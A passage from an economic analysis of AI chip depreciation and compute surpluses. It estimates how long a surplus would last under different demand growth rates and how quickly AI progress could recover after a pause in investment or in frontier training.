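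Alderson also argues that chips now hold their value longer because their efficiency is improving more slowly. The article estimates that efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, which is slow compared with progress during the 1990s fiber boom, but still means that new chips would do almost four times as much work per watt after four years.

The surviving-stock example offers a rough way to estimate how fast demand could absorb a surplus. Suppose chips last six years, purchases stop, and demand falls to a fraction of the existing chips' capacity. The surplus ends when demand has grown enough to use all the capacity of the chips that still work.

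| Demand just after the fall | No growth | 20% growth a year | 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the stock | 5.2 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| A tenth of the stock | 5.9 years | 5.6 years | 4.7 years |

No AI surplus in this example lasts more than six years, whereas a tenfold surplus of fiber would have lasted about 10 to 14 years at those growth rates for traffic and capacity. More efficient software would make the AI surplus last longer, because the same chips could meet more demand. Chips in storage might also last more than six years, but they would become obsolete. For a surplus to last a decade, demand would have to stay very low and owners would have to keep maintaining machines that earned almost nothing.

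### The pace of AI after investment returned

Suppose investment stops for four years and then returns to its old level. Purchases in the last year before the pause made up 60 percent of the stock. If the cost of computing fell 30 percent a year during the pause, the same money would now buy 2.5 times the old stock each year. The 84 percent of old chips that survived would then equal about four months of purchases. If chips had not improved, the surviving chips would equal about 17 months of purchases.

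The buildings and power supplies would save more time. Alderson puts the wait for new chips at six to 12 months and the time to build a data center at two to three years. A company with ready sites could skip most of the construction time. If work per watt improved 40 percent a year during the slump, each site could also do 3.8 times as much computing as before with the same electricity.

That would make the first year or two of a recovery unusually fast, especially if researchers had spent the slump finding better algorithms on cheap chips. It would not make up for the lost years, because the stock would have been 39 times as large after four years if it had kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The recovery could also be slower than these figures imply if chip and packaging suppliers had closed production lines. Old chips would then be more valuable, since there would be few new ones to replace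 them.

If only frontier training halted, the recovery would be different, because companies would probably keep buying chips to run existing models. If the stock of chips grew by 50 percent a year during a four-year halt, it would be about five times as large when training resumed. Companies could switch part of it to training within weeks, so the first new models might use far more computing than any earlier ones. The amount would depend on whether the owners had kept paying for fast links between chips that were mostly used to serve users.
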